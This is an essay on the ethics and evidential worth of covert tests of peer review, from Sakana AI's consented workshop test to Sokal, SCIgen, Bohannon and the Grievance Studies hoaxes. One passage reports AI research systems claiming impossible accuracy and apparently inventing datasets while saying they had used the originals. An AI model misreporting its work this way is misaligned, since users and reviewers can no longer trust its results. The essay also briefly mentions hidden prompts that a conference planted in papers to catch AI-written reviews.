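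The reply that a test only reveals that the trust was misplaced is partly true of a journal that promises careful review and does none. It is less convincing when a careful reviewer believes that an experiment took place because the authors say so. Reviewing would be far too slow if nobody could assume that much, and journals learn little from being shown that a liar can exploit the assumption.

In *Human use of human subjects*, Kelman (1967) warned that deception was making psychologists' future volunteers "increasingly distrustful of us", so that the more research psychologists did, the harder it became. Reviewers are a shared resource in the same way. A company that deceives them gets all the benefit of its test, but the next authors to submit something unusual may meet more suspicion.

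Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed psychologists' evidence on whether this happens to volunteers, and the findings on resentment conflict. In some studies, people who had been deceived said they enjoyed the experiment more than people in an honest one did. In another, only the deceived participants called the experiment worthless and said they would not recommend it to a friend.

The evidence that suspicion changes behaviour is stronger. Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 studies that compared how much suspicious and trusting participants conformed to a group. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten studies, and there was no significant difference in the other four. Warnings had more effect when they were specific. People who heard only that some experiments involve deception mostly behaved as usual, while those who learned that they would be deceived, or what the experiment was really about, often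 behaved differently.

Suspicion caused by one experiment can do harm outside it. During a study of mock juries, for example, a participant had an epileptic seizure. Three of the five others said afterwards that they had wondered whether it was real, apparently because they had heard of a famous experiment with a faked one. Two of them looked around for hidden observers while they helped. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course.

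If reviewers are like these volunteers, simply knowing that covert tests occur will not change much. But a reviewer whom a company has fooled might treat the next strange but honest paper as a trick. This is a guess, since the studies are mostly decades old and none of them involved peer reviewers. Other things strain trust in reviewing far more than an occasional careful test does. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* cites a report in Nature that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference, so authors have reasons of their own to feel deceived. The objection that covert tests damage trust is much stronger when the testing is a regular practice, and any company that claims a right to do it has to allow its competitors the same right.

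### False work in the literature

A planted falsehood can last for decades. In 1974 the British Medical Journal printed a letter about "cello scrotum", a complaint supposedly caused by playing the cello. Elaine Murphy, a doctor, had made it up as a joke, and her husband signed the letter. Other medical writers later mentioned the condition as though it were real, and the couple did not confess until 2009. This falsehood probably harmed nobody, but a fake result about a drug dose could spread in the same way and harm patients before it was corrected.

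Retracting a planted paper does not fully solve the problem, because authors don't always look at what they cite. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article (not) written by our cofounder* (2025) describes a paper in a pharmaceutical journal that cited an article Ivan Oransky, the site's co-founder, never wrote. No tester had planted anything in this case, but if a reference to a nonexistent article can get into print, so can a reference to a retracted one.

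Unlike hoaxers, people who submit AI work in good faith may not know when their paper is false. Nihar Shah and colleagues gave research tasks to two AI systems, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, after adding noise to the data that made a perfect score impossible. According to Undark, AI Scientist-v2 still claimed 95% accuracy and sometimes 100%. Both systems seem at times to have invented a dataset, analysed it, and written in the final report that they had used the original. Newer systems may do this less often. But neither a company that relied on the finished paper alone nor the reviewers could have known that the data had been invented.

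Autoscience's practice of rerunning experiments is a good way to avoid polluting the literature, though it is hard to keep up for a company with more papers than it can read. Withdrawing papers before publication is better. Intology's public label on Zochi's paper is useful because it identifies who did the work, but it doesn't show whether the work is right. The danger of polluting the literature therefore counts against testers who let unchecked work reach print, but hardly at all against those who check it and withdraw it in time. The danger doesn't arise with exam scripts, because nobody cites them.

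### Whether testers could defend the deception in public

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that a lie is justifiable only if the liar could defend it openly to reasonable people, including people who see it from the deceived person's point of view. She required an audience because liars are biased judges of their own excuses. They tend to exaggerate the good a lie will do and overlook its effect on trust.

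Announcing a covert test afterwards does not satisfy Bok's condition, because the testers are then defending the deception only to people who can already admire the result. They would have to imagine explaining the plan to reviewers beforehand and defending it as a rule that others could follow too. Reviewers would quickly reject a rule that let any company send unlabelled AI papers to any workshop and announce the ones that were accepted, and Panda's refusal suggests what their objection would be.

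A more modest rule might work better. It would let researchers with nothing to sell send a journal a few sound papers that they had checked themselves, provided they withdrew the papers before publication and reported every outcome. Many reviewers might accept this, much as drivers accept unmarked police cars. But drivers know that such cars are on the road, and a publicly accountable authority decides how the police may use them. Reviewers could fairly ask for similar safeguards, with the journal agreeing to the tests in advance and telling its reviewers that they might receive a test paper.

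## The case for blind tests that the organisers have agreed to

Much of the complaint against covert demonstrations no longer applies when a journal agrees to a test in advance and tells its reviewers. People who hold the middle view accept the deception of hiding which entries are AI work if the people in charge of the process have agreed, the judges know that a test is under way, and nothing from the test enters the published record.

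Agreement can also improve the evidence. Organisers know how many entries the tester has sent, so the tester can't report one success and leave out nine failures. The organisers can also stop the test if something goes wrong.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The main example is the experiment that Sakana AI ran in early 2025 with researchers from the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford, and published in Nature in March 2026. Sakana AI chose the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which collects disappointing results from applied deep learning, because it covers a wide range of topics.

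The team first got permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board. It agreed with the organisers to submit only three papers, to avoid overburdening reviewers, and to withdraw all of them after review. The conference would then desk-reject the papers automatically, so keeping them out of print did not depend only on the team's good faith.

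Next, the team gave The AI Scientist the workshop's theme. According to *The AI Scientist-v2*, the system proposed about 20 ideas, then about 20 more after the team changed its instructions to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health. People picked three ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set of runs. Nobody edited the text, code or results. The team wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper past reviewers, not how often it would succeed, so the experiment does not show how good the system's average paper is.

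The workshop's organisers then told reviewers, in ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines*, that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and that it was "possible, though unlikely" that a reviewer would receive one. Anyone who preferred not to review an AI-generated paper could email the organisers by 11 February, more than two weeks before reviews were due, and the organisers would reassign their papers. If the organisers assigned papers at random, a reviewer with one paper had a 7% chance of getting an AI-generated one, but a reviewer with three had a chance of about 20%.

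*The AI Scientist-v2* is inconsistent about this notice. It says both that reviewers knew before they started that some papers might be AI work and that they learned of the experiment only after peer review. The guidelines support the first account, though reviewers may have learned the details later.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell short. The organisers knew that the team would withdraw the paper, so they skipped meta-review, the step in which they would normally have weighed the reviews and made a final decision. The paper was therefore never formally accepted. According to Yamada and colleagues, the organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it, though Sakana AI concedes that they could still have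 turned it down.

The withdrawal kept a doubtful paper out of the literature, although the team said it withdrew the paper to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for AI-generated research. The paper described a change to a neural network's training that failed to bring the hoped-for improvement. When the team inspected the code, it found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviewers whose reports the team published had raised this problem.

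The team asked the reviewers for permission before it published their reports. Two agreed, and the team left out the third report because its author did not reply.

### Fabricated manuscripts at cooperating journals

Medical journals ran tests on similar terms long before this, with invented papers instead of AI-written ones. An editor can send the same paper to 200 reviewers and decide at random who receives which version, whereas an outsider who submits a paper covertly usually gets two or three reviews.

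*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes an early example by Baxt and colleagues at the Annals of Emergency Medicine. In 1994 the journal told all its reviewers that it would soon evaluate their performance, without saying how or when, and that they could opt out. Two months later, it sent 262 reviewers a report of a made-up trial of a migraine drug, with 10 major errors and 13 minor ones. For instance, the invented researchers had flipped a coin at midnight to decide which treatment to use the next day.

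The journal received 203 reviews. The reviewers missed 68% of the major errors, but only 15 of them recommended acceptance, and Boudreau thinks it fair to expect that a journal would regularly reject such a paper. The reviewers therefore seem to have been better at rejecting the paper than at finding its errors. A covert tester who received only a rejection letter and two or three reports would have had trouble seeing either pattern.

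Other experimenters compared different versions of a paper. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney asked 75 reviewers to judge manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. He found a strong bias against results that contradicted the reviewers' own views. However, only 67 reviewers, divided among five versions, completed their reviews, so Boudreau doubts that the study can show how large the bias was.

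In 2008 and 2009, Emerson, Leopold and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test for bias towards positive results. They wrote two versions of a paper about an invented trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after surgery. In one version, one treatment worked better, and in the other there was no clear difference between them. The methods sections were identical, and both versions contained the same five errors. The team randomly assigned the versions to 238 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews.

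Reviewers of the positive version recommended publication in 97.3% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the other version. They also found fewer errors, 0.41 on average against 0.85, and gave the identical methods section a higher score, 8.24 against 7.53. Science News' *Journal bias* gives separate figures for the two journals. The difference in recommendations came mostly from the Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery, where 98% recommended the positive version and 71% the other. At Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research, the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

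Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research later cooperated in a test of whether reviewers favour famous authors. Okike and colleagues sent the journal's reviewers an invented paper with five subtle errors. Some reviewers saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons named as authors, and others saw no names. Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, against 68% of those who did not, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) reports that the groups had 62 and 57 reviewers, and that both found fewer than one of the five errors on average.

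The comparisons make these results easy to interpret. A reader can see that a famous name changed orthopaedic reviewers' advice without knowing how often they normally recommend acceptance. The AI Scientist's papers competed with 40 others, but those were on different subjects. A willing editor could send the same AI-written paper to many reviewers, tell only some of them that an AI wrote it, and learn whether people mark down work they are told is AI-written, as AI reviewers do.

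These experiments used a lot of reviewers' time. At two to four hours each, the 210 reviews of the antibiotics paper took 420 to 840 hours, ten times as long as the reviews of the seven papers from Autoscience and Intology. Judged by hours alone, the surgeons' experiment would be far worse, but its reviewers had known for up to a year that a test paper might arrive and could have opted out.

Editors can often test peer review without a fake paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reviewed 22 randomised trials, 20 of which used papers that authors had submitted in the usual way.

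### Whether organisers can consent for reviewers

Organisers can agree to some things on behalf of a whole conference because they assign the papers and set the rules. ICBINB's guidelines said that language models were not eligible for authorship, and the organisers could make an exception, whereas an outsider could only have broken the rule. But organisers do not own their reviewers' time. Most reviewers are volunteers, whereas a company that authorises a fake phishing email pays the employees who receive it.

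Arguably, anyone who agrees to review has already left the choice of papers to the organisers. The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 relied on something like this argument when they measured how often two committees would reach the same decision. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) explains that the chairs had two separate groups review about a tenth of the submissions. They did not tell either group, in case knowing affected how people behaved. The experiment included 882 papers when the first reviews came out, which meant more than 2,600 extra reviews at three per paper.

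The authors knew slightly more than the reviewers. The call for papers had mentioned that the chairs would run randomised experiments, and authors whose papers had gone to two groups learned this just before they saw their reviews.

This seems acceptable even without the reviewers' consent, because they were doing their usual job. The papers were real, the authors could use the comments and the decisions counted. The conference accepted 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected, which raised its acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%. An organiser's consent is a weaker justification when the paper is invented or the tester plans to withdraw it, because the reviewers are then working mainly for the experiment and should have a say of their own.

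Organisers may also want a test for reasons their reviewers don't share. Baxt and his two co-authors whom Boudreau identifies as editors tested their own journal's reviewers and published the results there. Leopold was an associate editor at one of the two journals he studied. An ethics board is a useful check on such interests. Baxt's team had approval from one, and the University of British Columbia also reviewed the AI Scientist team's links with Sakana AI, where several authors were employees or consultants. But both boards belonged to a researcher's own institution, so they were not wholly independent either.

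Even organisers with nothing to gain can misjudge what their reviewers will accept. In 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who had an AI write their reports. The test had the organisers' agreement because it was their own idea, but The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a backlash on social media, with some scientists saying that the trick eroded trust.

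### How much a notice has to tell

A general notice with a chance to opt out is an easy way to give reviewers a say. The notices in these experiments varied widely in how much they revealed. Baxt's reviewers knew only that some kind of assessment was coming. The orthopaedic reviewers in Leopold's study knew that the manuscript might be a test, and the ICBINB reviewers knew exactly how many AI papers there were. In all of these experiments, silence counted as agreement. A reviewer who skimmed the ICBINB guidelines could easily have missed the one paragraph about AI papers and taken part without knowing it.

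The ICBINB guidelines also do not mention that a company was involved, or that the team would withdraw the papers whatever the reviewers thought. Unless the organisers had told reviewers more elsewhere, a reviewer who shared Ammanabrolu's objection to unpaid work for AI companies had no way to act on it. Someone who reviews to help decide what gets published might also have declined if they had known the papers would be withdrawn.

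Naming the company would not have helped anyone guess which papers were AI-generated. Mentioning the withdrawal might have made reviewers less careful with a paper that looked suspicious, but the risk is small. A fair notice would tell reviewers everything except what would identify the test papers, and would particularly make clear who stands to gain.

There is some evidence that a general notice does little harm to a test. In a 1998 trial at the BMJ, Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a real article with its authors' consent. Four groups of reviewers knew that they were taking part in a study of peer review, and a fifth did not. The groups found between 1.7 and 2.1 errors on average, with no significant difference between them. Boudreau warns that each group had only a few dozen reviewers, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers also did not tell reviewers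 about the planted errors, and a more specific notice might have affected the results more.

Keeping information from reviewers can make research harder to check. Medical researchers normally register a trial publicly before it starts, so that readers can see whether they changed their question after seeing the results. Okike's team decided not to, in case reviewers came across the entry, according to the trial record on MedPath. The team submitted the record in April 2016, eight months after the study ended, according to the copy on Syfrah. It could have left a dated plan with an ethics board instead, which would have protected it against suspicion without alerting the reviewers.

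### Venues that refuse

A tester who asks for permission has to accept a refusal, as Sakana AI did from Panda's workshop, so only willing venues are tested. *The present and future of peer review* raises the same problem about randomised trials of reviewing in general: consent is hard to get, the journals that take part may not be representative, and some scientific circles are unfriendly to auditing.

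A venue may agree to a blind test because it is more curious about AI than others are, and not because it has little to fear, as defenders of covert tests suspect. Aaron Schein, one of the ICBINB organisers, told Scientific American that nobody could take away the power to generate AI papers. An organiser who believes that has a good reason to find out early how reviewers cope with such papers, and may be more open to them than a colleague who hopes to keep them out.

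How much this matters depends on the claim. One willing workshop is enough to show that an AI system can write a paper that satisfies some workshop's reviewers, but not to estimate how often such papers would succeed at workshops in general. Yamada and colleagues say they submitted to no other venue, which rules out a string of unreported rejections. Testers should also say how many venues they asked and how many refused. They should be slow to treat a refusal as a sign of poor reviewing, because an organiser may want to spare volunteers the work.

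It is harder to say who could authorise a test that an institution does not want. ICLR's leadership had to approve the experiment at ICBINB, and could perhaps have ordered a reluctant workshop to take part. A publisher could do the same with its journals. Such an order would technically satisfy the middle view, but it would override the organisers who deal with the reviewers and know how much they can take on. Unlike a US federal agency, which answers to Congress, an independent journal has nobody above it to authorise a test.

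Journals could instead agree to tests before anyone has a particular test in mind. An index that lists reputable journals, for example, could make occasional test papers a condition of listing, much as restaurants accept surprise hygiene inspections. Each journal would tell its reviewers about the arrangement when they signed up, and pay for their time if it could. Its editors would not know when a test was coming, which would also address the defenders' complaint that an institution can prepare for a test it has authorised. Somebody would have to run the scheme and publish every result, including those that embarrassed well-known journals.

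Such a scheme would still miss journals that don't care about being respectable, including any that will print almost anything for a fee. They would never agree to a test, and a warning would only help them hide how little they check. Someone who takes the middle view strictly could not test them covertly, but could study them in other ways, such as by examining the papers they have already published. A more flexible supporter could allow an exception where a journal is probably harming the public and nobody has the authority to inspect it. The tester would then have to show that the harm was serious, and the exception would not cover an ordinary workshop whose organisers had said no.

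## What academic hoaxes showed about the journals they fooled

People were secretly testing academic journals decades before an AI system could write a passable paper. In most of these tests they submitted work they believed to be worthless, but one of the best known used good work.

### Published articles sent back to the same journals

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 articles to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The articles were by psychologists at prestigious American departments, and each came from a different respected journal. Peters and Ceci replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential.

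Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission. Nine articles went on to full review, and the journals rejected eight. Of the 18 reviewers, 16 advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

The rejections can be explained without assuming that reviewers had been impressed by famous departments the first time or were prejudiced against Tri-Valley the second time. These journals rejected 80% of what they received. If each of the nine articles had the usual 20% chance of acceptance, the journals would reject at least eight of them about 44% of the time.

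The rejections still need explaining, because the articles had all passed review at the same journals before. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers' verdicts are unreliable than that prestige sways them. Even the conclusion about unreliability needs some caution, because a reviewer could have found an article's results stale without remembering where they came from.

To isolate the effect of prestige, Peters and Ceci could also have sent out the same articles under invented names from famous universities. Okike's team later made this kind of comparison at an orthopaedic journal and found that famous names helped. Peters and Ceci did not insist that prejudice explained their data, and discussed several interpretations. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) joked that they obviously didn't know his "author's formula" for getting published, which he had drawn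 from research on journals. It tells authors to avoid important problems and surprising results, and not to write clearly. The formula may work, but Peters and Ceci's experiment can't confirm it because it had no comparison group.

### Sokal's parody in Social Text

In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published a parody called "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" in Social Text, a journal of cultural studies. The editors printed it as a serious article in a special issue on the "Science Wars", a dispute over how far scientific knowledge is a product of society. Three weeks later Sokal revealed the hoax in the magazine Lingua Franca. He explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he had written the article so that any competent physicist or mathematician would see it was a spoof. For instance, it connects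 a basic axiom about when two sets are equal with feminist demands for equality.

One acceptance by one journal cannot show how often journals accept hoaxes, and Social Text was an odd journal to generalise from. The Finnish sociologist Lagerspetz (2020) points out that it was not peer reviewed and was outside the mainstream of cultural studies. Its editors had asked Sokal for changes, which he refused to make, and they were keen to have a respected physicist in an issue about dialogue between disciplines. Lagerspetz concludes that the affair shows something about the authority of a physics professor but nothing about peer review.

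Sokal came to agree with much of this. When he revealed the hoax, he took it as a sign of declining rigour in parts of the humanities. A year later, in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (Sokal, 1997), he called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled" and wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the mere fact of publication. He thought it proved only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty by publishing an article on quantum physics that they admitted they could not understand, without asking anyone who could. In his view, it did not prove that cultural studies is nonsense, or even that its standards are generally lax.

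Sokal thought the content of the parody mattered more, as he had already argued in *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*. He built the parody around the silliest statements about mathematics and physics he could find by prominent French and American intellectuals. The quotations are genuine, so readers can look them up and judge whether they are as foolish as he thought. This part of his case would be just as strong if Social Text had rejected the article. He could have made it in an honest essay, though far fewer people would have read one.

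The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected to Sokal's hoax that scholarship depends on trusting people to be sincere, so a deception proves little. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They granted that reviewers have to trust an experiment's reported methods and results, which they usually can't verify. But Sokal had submitted a philosophical argument, which the editors could judge by reading it, whether or not he believed it.

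This is a good answer to Fish, but it means that a hoaxer must show that the argument was bad. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg imagined an economist at a labour union who sends a conservative magazine an argument against raising the minimum wage that the economist thinks is false. If the magazine prints it, the argument might still be sound. Sokal could show that his argument was bad because many of his mistakes were elementary, but later hoaxers had more trouble doing this.

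### SCIgen's computer-generated papers

In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that generates fake, meaningless computer-science papers. It uses a handwritten grammar to put random jargon into well-formed sentences, and it adds graphs, figures and citations. Unlike a modern language model, it was not trained on existing text.

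The students sent two of these papers to the World Multi-Conference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy". According to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*, Stribling said the acceptance proved the students' point.

The conference organisers accepted "Rooter", which was generated by SCIgen, as a "non-reviewed paper", so there is no sign that it fooled a reviewer. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) treats the acceptance of SCIgen papers as early evidence that scrutiny can miss generated nonsense. But possibly nobody scrutinised "Rooter" at all. Its acceptance is damning for the conference, but it is not evidence of how well reviewers read.

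The students also picked a conference that they expected to fail their test. MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* web page recommends using the program on conferences "that you suspect might have very low submission standards". Ten years later, in MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, Stribling said that they had wanted to get back at people who were spamming them and perhaps make others more aware of the practice. A weak target suits that purpose, and is a problem only when somebody cites "Rooter" as evidence about computer-science conferences in general.

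The students gave the program away, and other people used it to get papers into print, some as pranks and some perhaps to lengthen their publication lists. Researchers could then look for these papers and estimate how common they were. *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* describes software that searches published work for SCIgen papers, and publishers later removed more than 120 that a French researcher had found. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, 2021) gives an estimate of 4.29 randomly generated papers per million across the literature. *AI vs. Human* (2023) cites an estimate of 75 SCIgen papers per million, or about one in 13,000, in computing and information science alone.

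A search like this deceives nobody and covers far more journals than a hoax can. But it cannot show how often reviewers were fooled, because nobody knows how many SCIgen papers journals rejected. It also depends on recognisable patterns in SCIgen's text.

### Bohannon's test of 304 publishers

In 2013 John Bohannon, a biologist and science writer, avoided the problem of the single case by testing hundreds of journals. For the magazine Science, he submitted fake papers with blatant scientific flaws to 304 publishers of open-access journals, which anyone can read free and many of which charge authors a fee instead. Of these publishers, 167 were listed only in the Directory of Open Access Journals, 121 were only on Jeffrey Beall's list of possible predatory publishers (those suspected of taking fees without doing proper checks), and 16 were on both.

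By the time Science went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Another 29 seemed to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering it. So 62% of the journals that reached a decision accepted a paper they should have rejected. CJR's *Openly accessible* (2013) calls the hoax by far the most ambitious attempt to check the rigour of open-access reviewing.

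Bohannon's "Who's Afraid of Peer Review?" is strong evidence about the journals it tested. The flaws were visible in the fake paper itself, so an editor who accepted it can't claim that reviewers have to trust the data. The exact acceptance rate is less informative because it depends on how Bohannon chose his sample. Beall had already listed 137 of the 304 publishers as suspect, and a sample with fewer of these would probably have produced fewer acceptances.

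The main complaint was that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals. *The Science Peer Review Sting* argues that to show a problem specific to open access, he needed to submit to subscription journals too, perhaps matched by field, age and number of citations. The biologist Michael Eisen made a similar point in a joke post, which Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review* lists among the responses. He pretended to confess that, to expose subscription journals, he had written a notorious paper about arsenic in DNA that Science had in fact published.

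*The Science Peer Review Sting* predicts that open-access journals would still have accepted the paper more often. That may well be right, but Bohannon's figures cannot confirm it.

In Bohannon's defence, Science did not condemn all open-access publishing. Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open-access publishing* (2013) quotes the magazine's introduction as saying that the open-access world "includes many legitimate journals" but that abuse is "prevalent". A claim that open access makes reviewing worse needs a comparison with other journals, but a claim that many open-access journals accept hopeless papers does not, because no journal should accept them.

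Older experiments are a poor substitute for this missing comparison. Only 7% of Baxt's reviewers recommended accepting the invented migraine trial, but this can't be fairly compared with Bohannon's 62% because Baxt's reviewers read a different paper, knew that the journal would be assessing them, and were advising an editor rather than making the decision. For a fair comparison, a tester has to send the same paper to both kinds of journal under the same conditions.

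### The Grievance Studies papers

In 2017 and 2018 James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian tried to expose what they called "grievance studies", fields such as gender studies and critical race theory that they thought put political aims before truth.

Lindsay and Peter Boghossian had already tried one hoax, a paper arguing, among other things, that the penis as a concept causes climate change. Lagerspetz writes that they failed to place it in a Nordic journal of masculinity studies. It appeared instead in a low-standard journal with no direct connection to gender studies, and an anonymous benefactor paid the journal's fee. In *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), their account of the larger project, the hoaxers accept that much of the criticism was legitimate and that the journal was so poor that the hoax "could not prove much" about gender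 studies.

They set stricter rules for the larger project. They would aim almost entirely at ranked journals, pay no fees, and admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked. They wrote 20 papers in ten months. One, credited to an invented author, Helen Wilson, described a supposed "rape culture" among dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon, and drew lessons from it about training men. Another reworked part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in feminist language.

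Journalists started looking for Helen Wilson, so the three had to go public early. By then journals had accepted seven papers and published four of them. The hoaxers were still trying to publish another seven and had given up on the remaining six. Boghossian's university, Portland State, later brought research ethics proceedings against him.

To their credit, the three had published the reviews and their correspondence with editors, so Lagerspetz could reconstruct the project as if it had been an experiment. He counted 19 manuscripts, submitted 28 times in total. Seven of the 21 final decisions were acceptances. Journals had sent 11 of the manuscripts (58%) to reviewers, whereas the hoaxers put the share at 80%. One of the seven accepted pieces was a literary text that had not been peer reviewed.

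The success rate depends heavily on what one counts. The seven acceptances are 35% of the 20 papers, 33% of the final decisions and 25% of the 28 submissions. Lindsay once mentioned 48 submissions on Twitter, a figure for which Lagerspetz cites the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi. That number seems to include early attempts that the project's website leaves out. If it is right, the rate falls to 15%. No single rate is the correct one, but a reader told only that seven papers were accepted will probably imagine a rate higher than 15%.

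The hoaxers said they had submitted to the best journals in the relevant fields. Lagerspetz checked this using impact factors, which measure how often a journal's recent articles are cited. The journals that accepted a paper were cited less, with an average impact factor of 0.891, compared with 1.583 for those that rejected one. Lagerspetz found it unclear how the hoaxers had chosen their targets. The hoaxers also did not disclose who had funded the project, which leaves open whether the funders influenced that choice.

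#### Help from the reviewers

The project began as a test of whether respected journals in these fields would publish obvious hoaxes. By November 2017 the three had found that the journals would not, and they admit they were wrong to expect otherwise. This result favours the journals and deserves more attention than it usually gets.

After that they began studying the reviewers' comments, doing what the reviewers asked and resubmitting. Lagerspetz counted 37 reviews, averaging 1,037 words, with 97 suggestions for further reading in total. One reviewer remarked that authors rarely followed comments so conscientiously. Lagerspetz thought the project ended up testing whether three people trained in mathematics, philosophy and history could learn, with expert help, to write credible papers in neighbouring fields.

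The hoaxers called their project a "reflexive ethnography", meaning that they studied an academic culture by joining it, and conceded that it was not "particularly controlled". They considered the reviewers' comments more revealing in many ways than the acceptances, because reviewers had often asked them to make their papers more politically biased. If reviewers did that, it is a serious criticism that an acceptance rate could not capture. But to show that the problem is peculiar to these fields, someone would need to read reviews from other fields in the same way.

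#### Invented data and doubtful absurdity

Of the six papers that passed peer review, three reported invented research. The dog-park paper claimed nearly 1,000 hours of observation. Reviewers rightly asked for more detail about the methods, and the next version included it. Such an acceptance is weak evidence of bad reviewing by the standard Paul Boghossian and Nagel set in defending Sokal, because reviewers have no practical way to tell when someone has made up a plausible dataset.

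The hoaxers could fairly answer that some of their data were implausible. The invented Helen Wilson claimed to have inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs while questioning their owners about their own sexuality. But the hoaxers exaggerate how little the reviewers noticed. They write that, apart from one claim about the dogs, none of the silliness "raised so much as a single reviewer eyebrow". Yet in their own list of results, they mention a reviewer who doubted the data in a paper about the restaurant chain Hooters, and they quote a reviewer who told them to remove the statistics from a paper on pornography because it made no sense to analyse four people that way.

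The papers without data are better evidence, but only if their arguments were bad. In *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, Cole objects that the three hoaxers never tested whether their ideas were absurd. One paper proposed that bodybuilding should make room for displays of fat bodies. Many readers will find that silly, but reviewers were not necessarily wrong to let it through. In *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021), the hoaxers defended their methods but agreed with Cole that nobody should think of their papers as hoaxes and that the journal should reinstate the bodybuilding article. It is hard to see how the journal was wrong to publish an article that the hoaxers themselves want back in print.

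The hoaxers could have run a blind comparison, asking independent scholars to rate the hoax papers alongside genuine articles from the same journals. Low scores for the hoax papers alone would suggest that the reviewers had let in unusually bad work, while equally low scores for the genuine articles would support the hoaxers' complaint about the field.

#### No other disciplines

The hoaxers write that peer review works "extremely well" in most fields, but they sent nothing to journals in the fields they respected. Lagerspetz objects that without a comparison nobody can say whether the fields they chose are easier to fool than others, and notes that reports of scientific fraud come from every field. Respected physics journals also published papers by the Bogdanoff twins that many physicists considered meaningless.

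al-Gharbi (2018) says that the hoaxers hold up their publications as proof that whole areas of research are defined by groupthink and biased reasoning. Their account in Areo is more careful in places. It denies that the project shows academia to be corrupt, and asks readers only to doubt the rigour of some scholarship in these fields. The evidence gives some support to that modest claim. It does not justify their call for every major university to review these fields, because they never tested whether the problem is worse there than elsewhere.

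### What carries over to AI submissions

A careless journal helps a hoaxer, who needs bad work to be accepted, but it undermines a company's demonstration of an AI system, because acceptance there is little evidence that the work is good. SCIgen had a paper accepted in 2005 even though it could not do research at all. If the battery team had sent its paper to one of the 157 journals that accepted Bohannon's, we would have learned almost nothing about its system from an acceptance.

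Peters and Ceci's experiment is closer to an AI demonstration than the other hoaxes are, because they submitted good work. The journals rejected eight of nine articles that they had already published, so a few rejections are weak evidence that an AI system cannot write a publishable paper.

The two kinds of test also need different control submissions. Bohannon needed to send the same bad paper to subscription journals, and the Grievance Studies authors needed to send comparable fakes to journals in other disciplines. Someone testing an AI needs to know how the chosen journal treats good and bad work, so the obvious controls are a sound human paper and a deliberately flawed one, both sent to that journal. If the journal accepts all three papers, the AI paper's success means little. If it accepts the sound paper and rejects the flawed one, the AI paper's acceptance is stronger evidence, although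 three papers are too few to settle anything.

Controls make a covert test harder to justify because they add a second deception and, in this example, triple the reviewers' work. A venue's acceptance rate is easier to obtain, but it does not show what kind of paper the venue rejects. A workshop could accept 70 per cent of its submissions, a high rate, and still reject every bad one if most were sound.

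Revision matters less in an AI demonstration than in a hoax. Answering reviewers is an ordinary part of research, so a system that improves its paper in response to their comments has shown a useful skill. The tester should publish both the first and final versions and say who made the revisions. Humans corresponded with the reviewers about Zochi's computational-linguistics paper, so its acceptance is not evidence that Zochi could have done this alone.

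Covert tests of AI can also involve invented data, because an AI system may make up results without its users' knowledge, as AI Scientist-v2 seems to have done. The tester therefore has to check the code and data before submitting.

Careless reviewing is also harder to prove with a modern AI paper than it was with SCIgen. Anyone who read a page of "Rooter" would have known something was wrong. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* describes AI-generated medical papers that were readable and well organised but had no empirical basis. A reviewer who accepts one of those may have read it carefully. To show negligence, a tester would have to point to a specific error visible on the page, as Sokal could.

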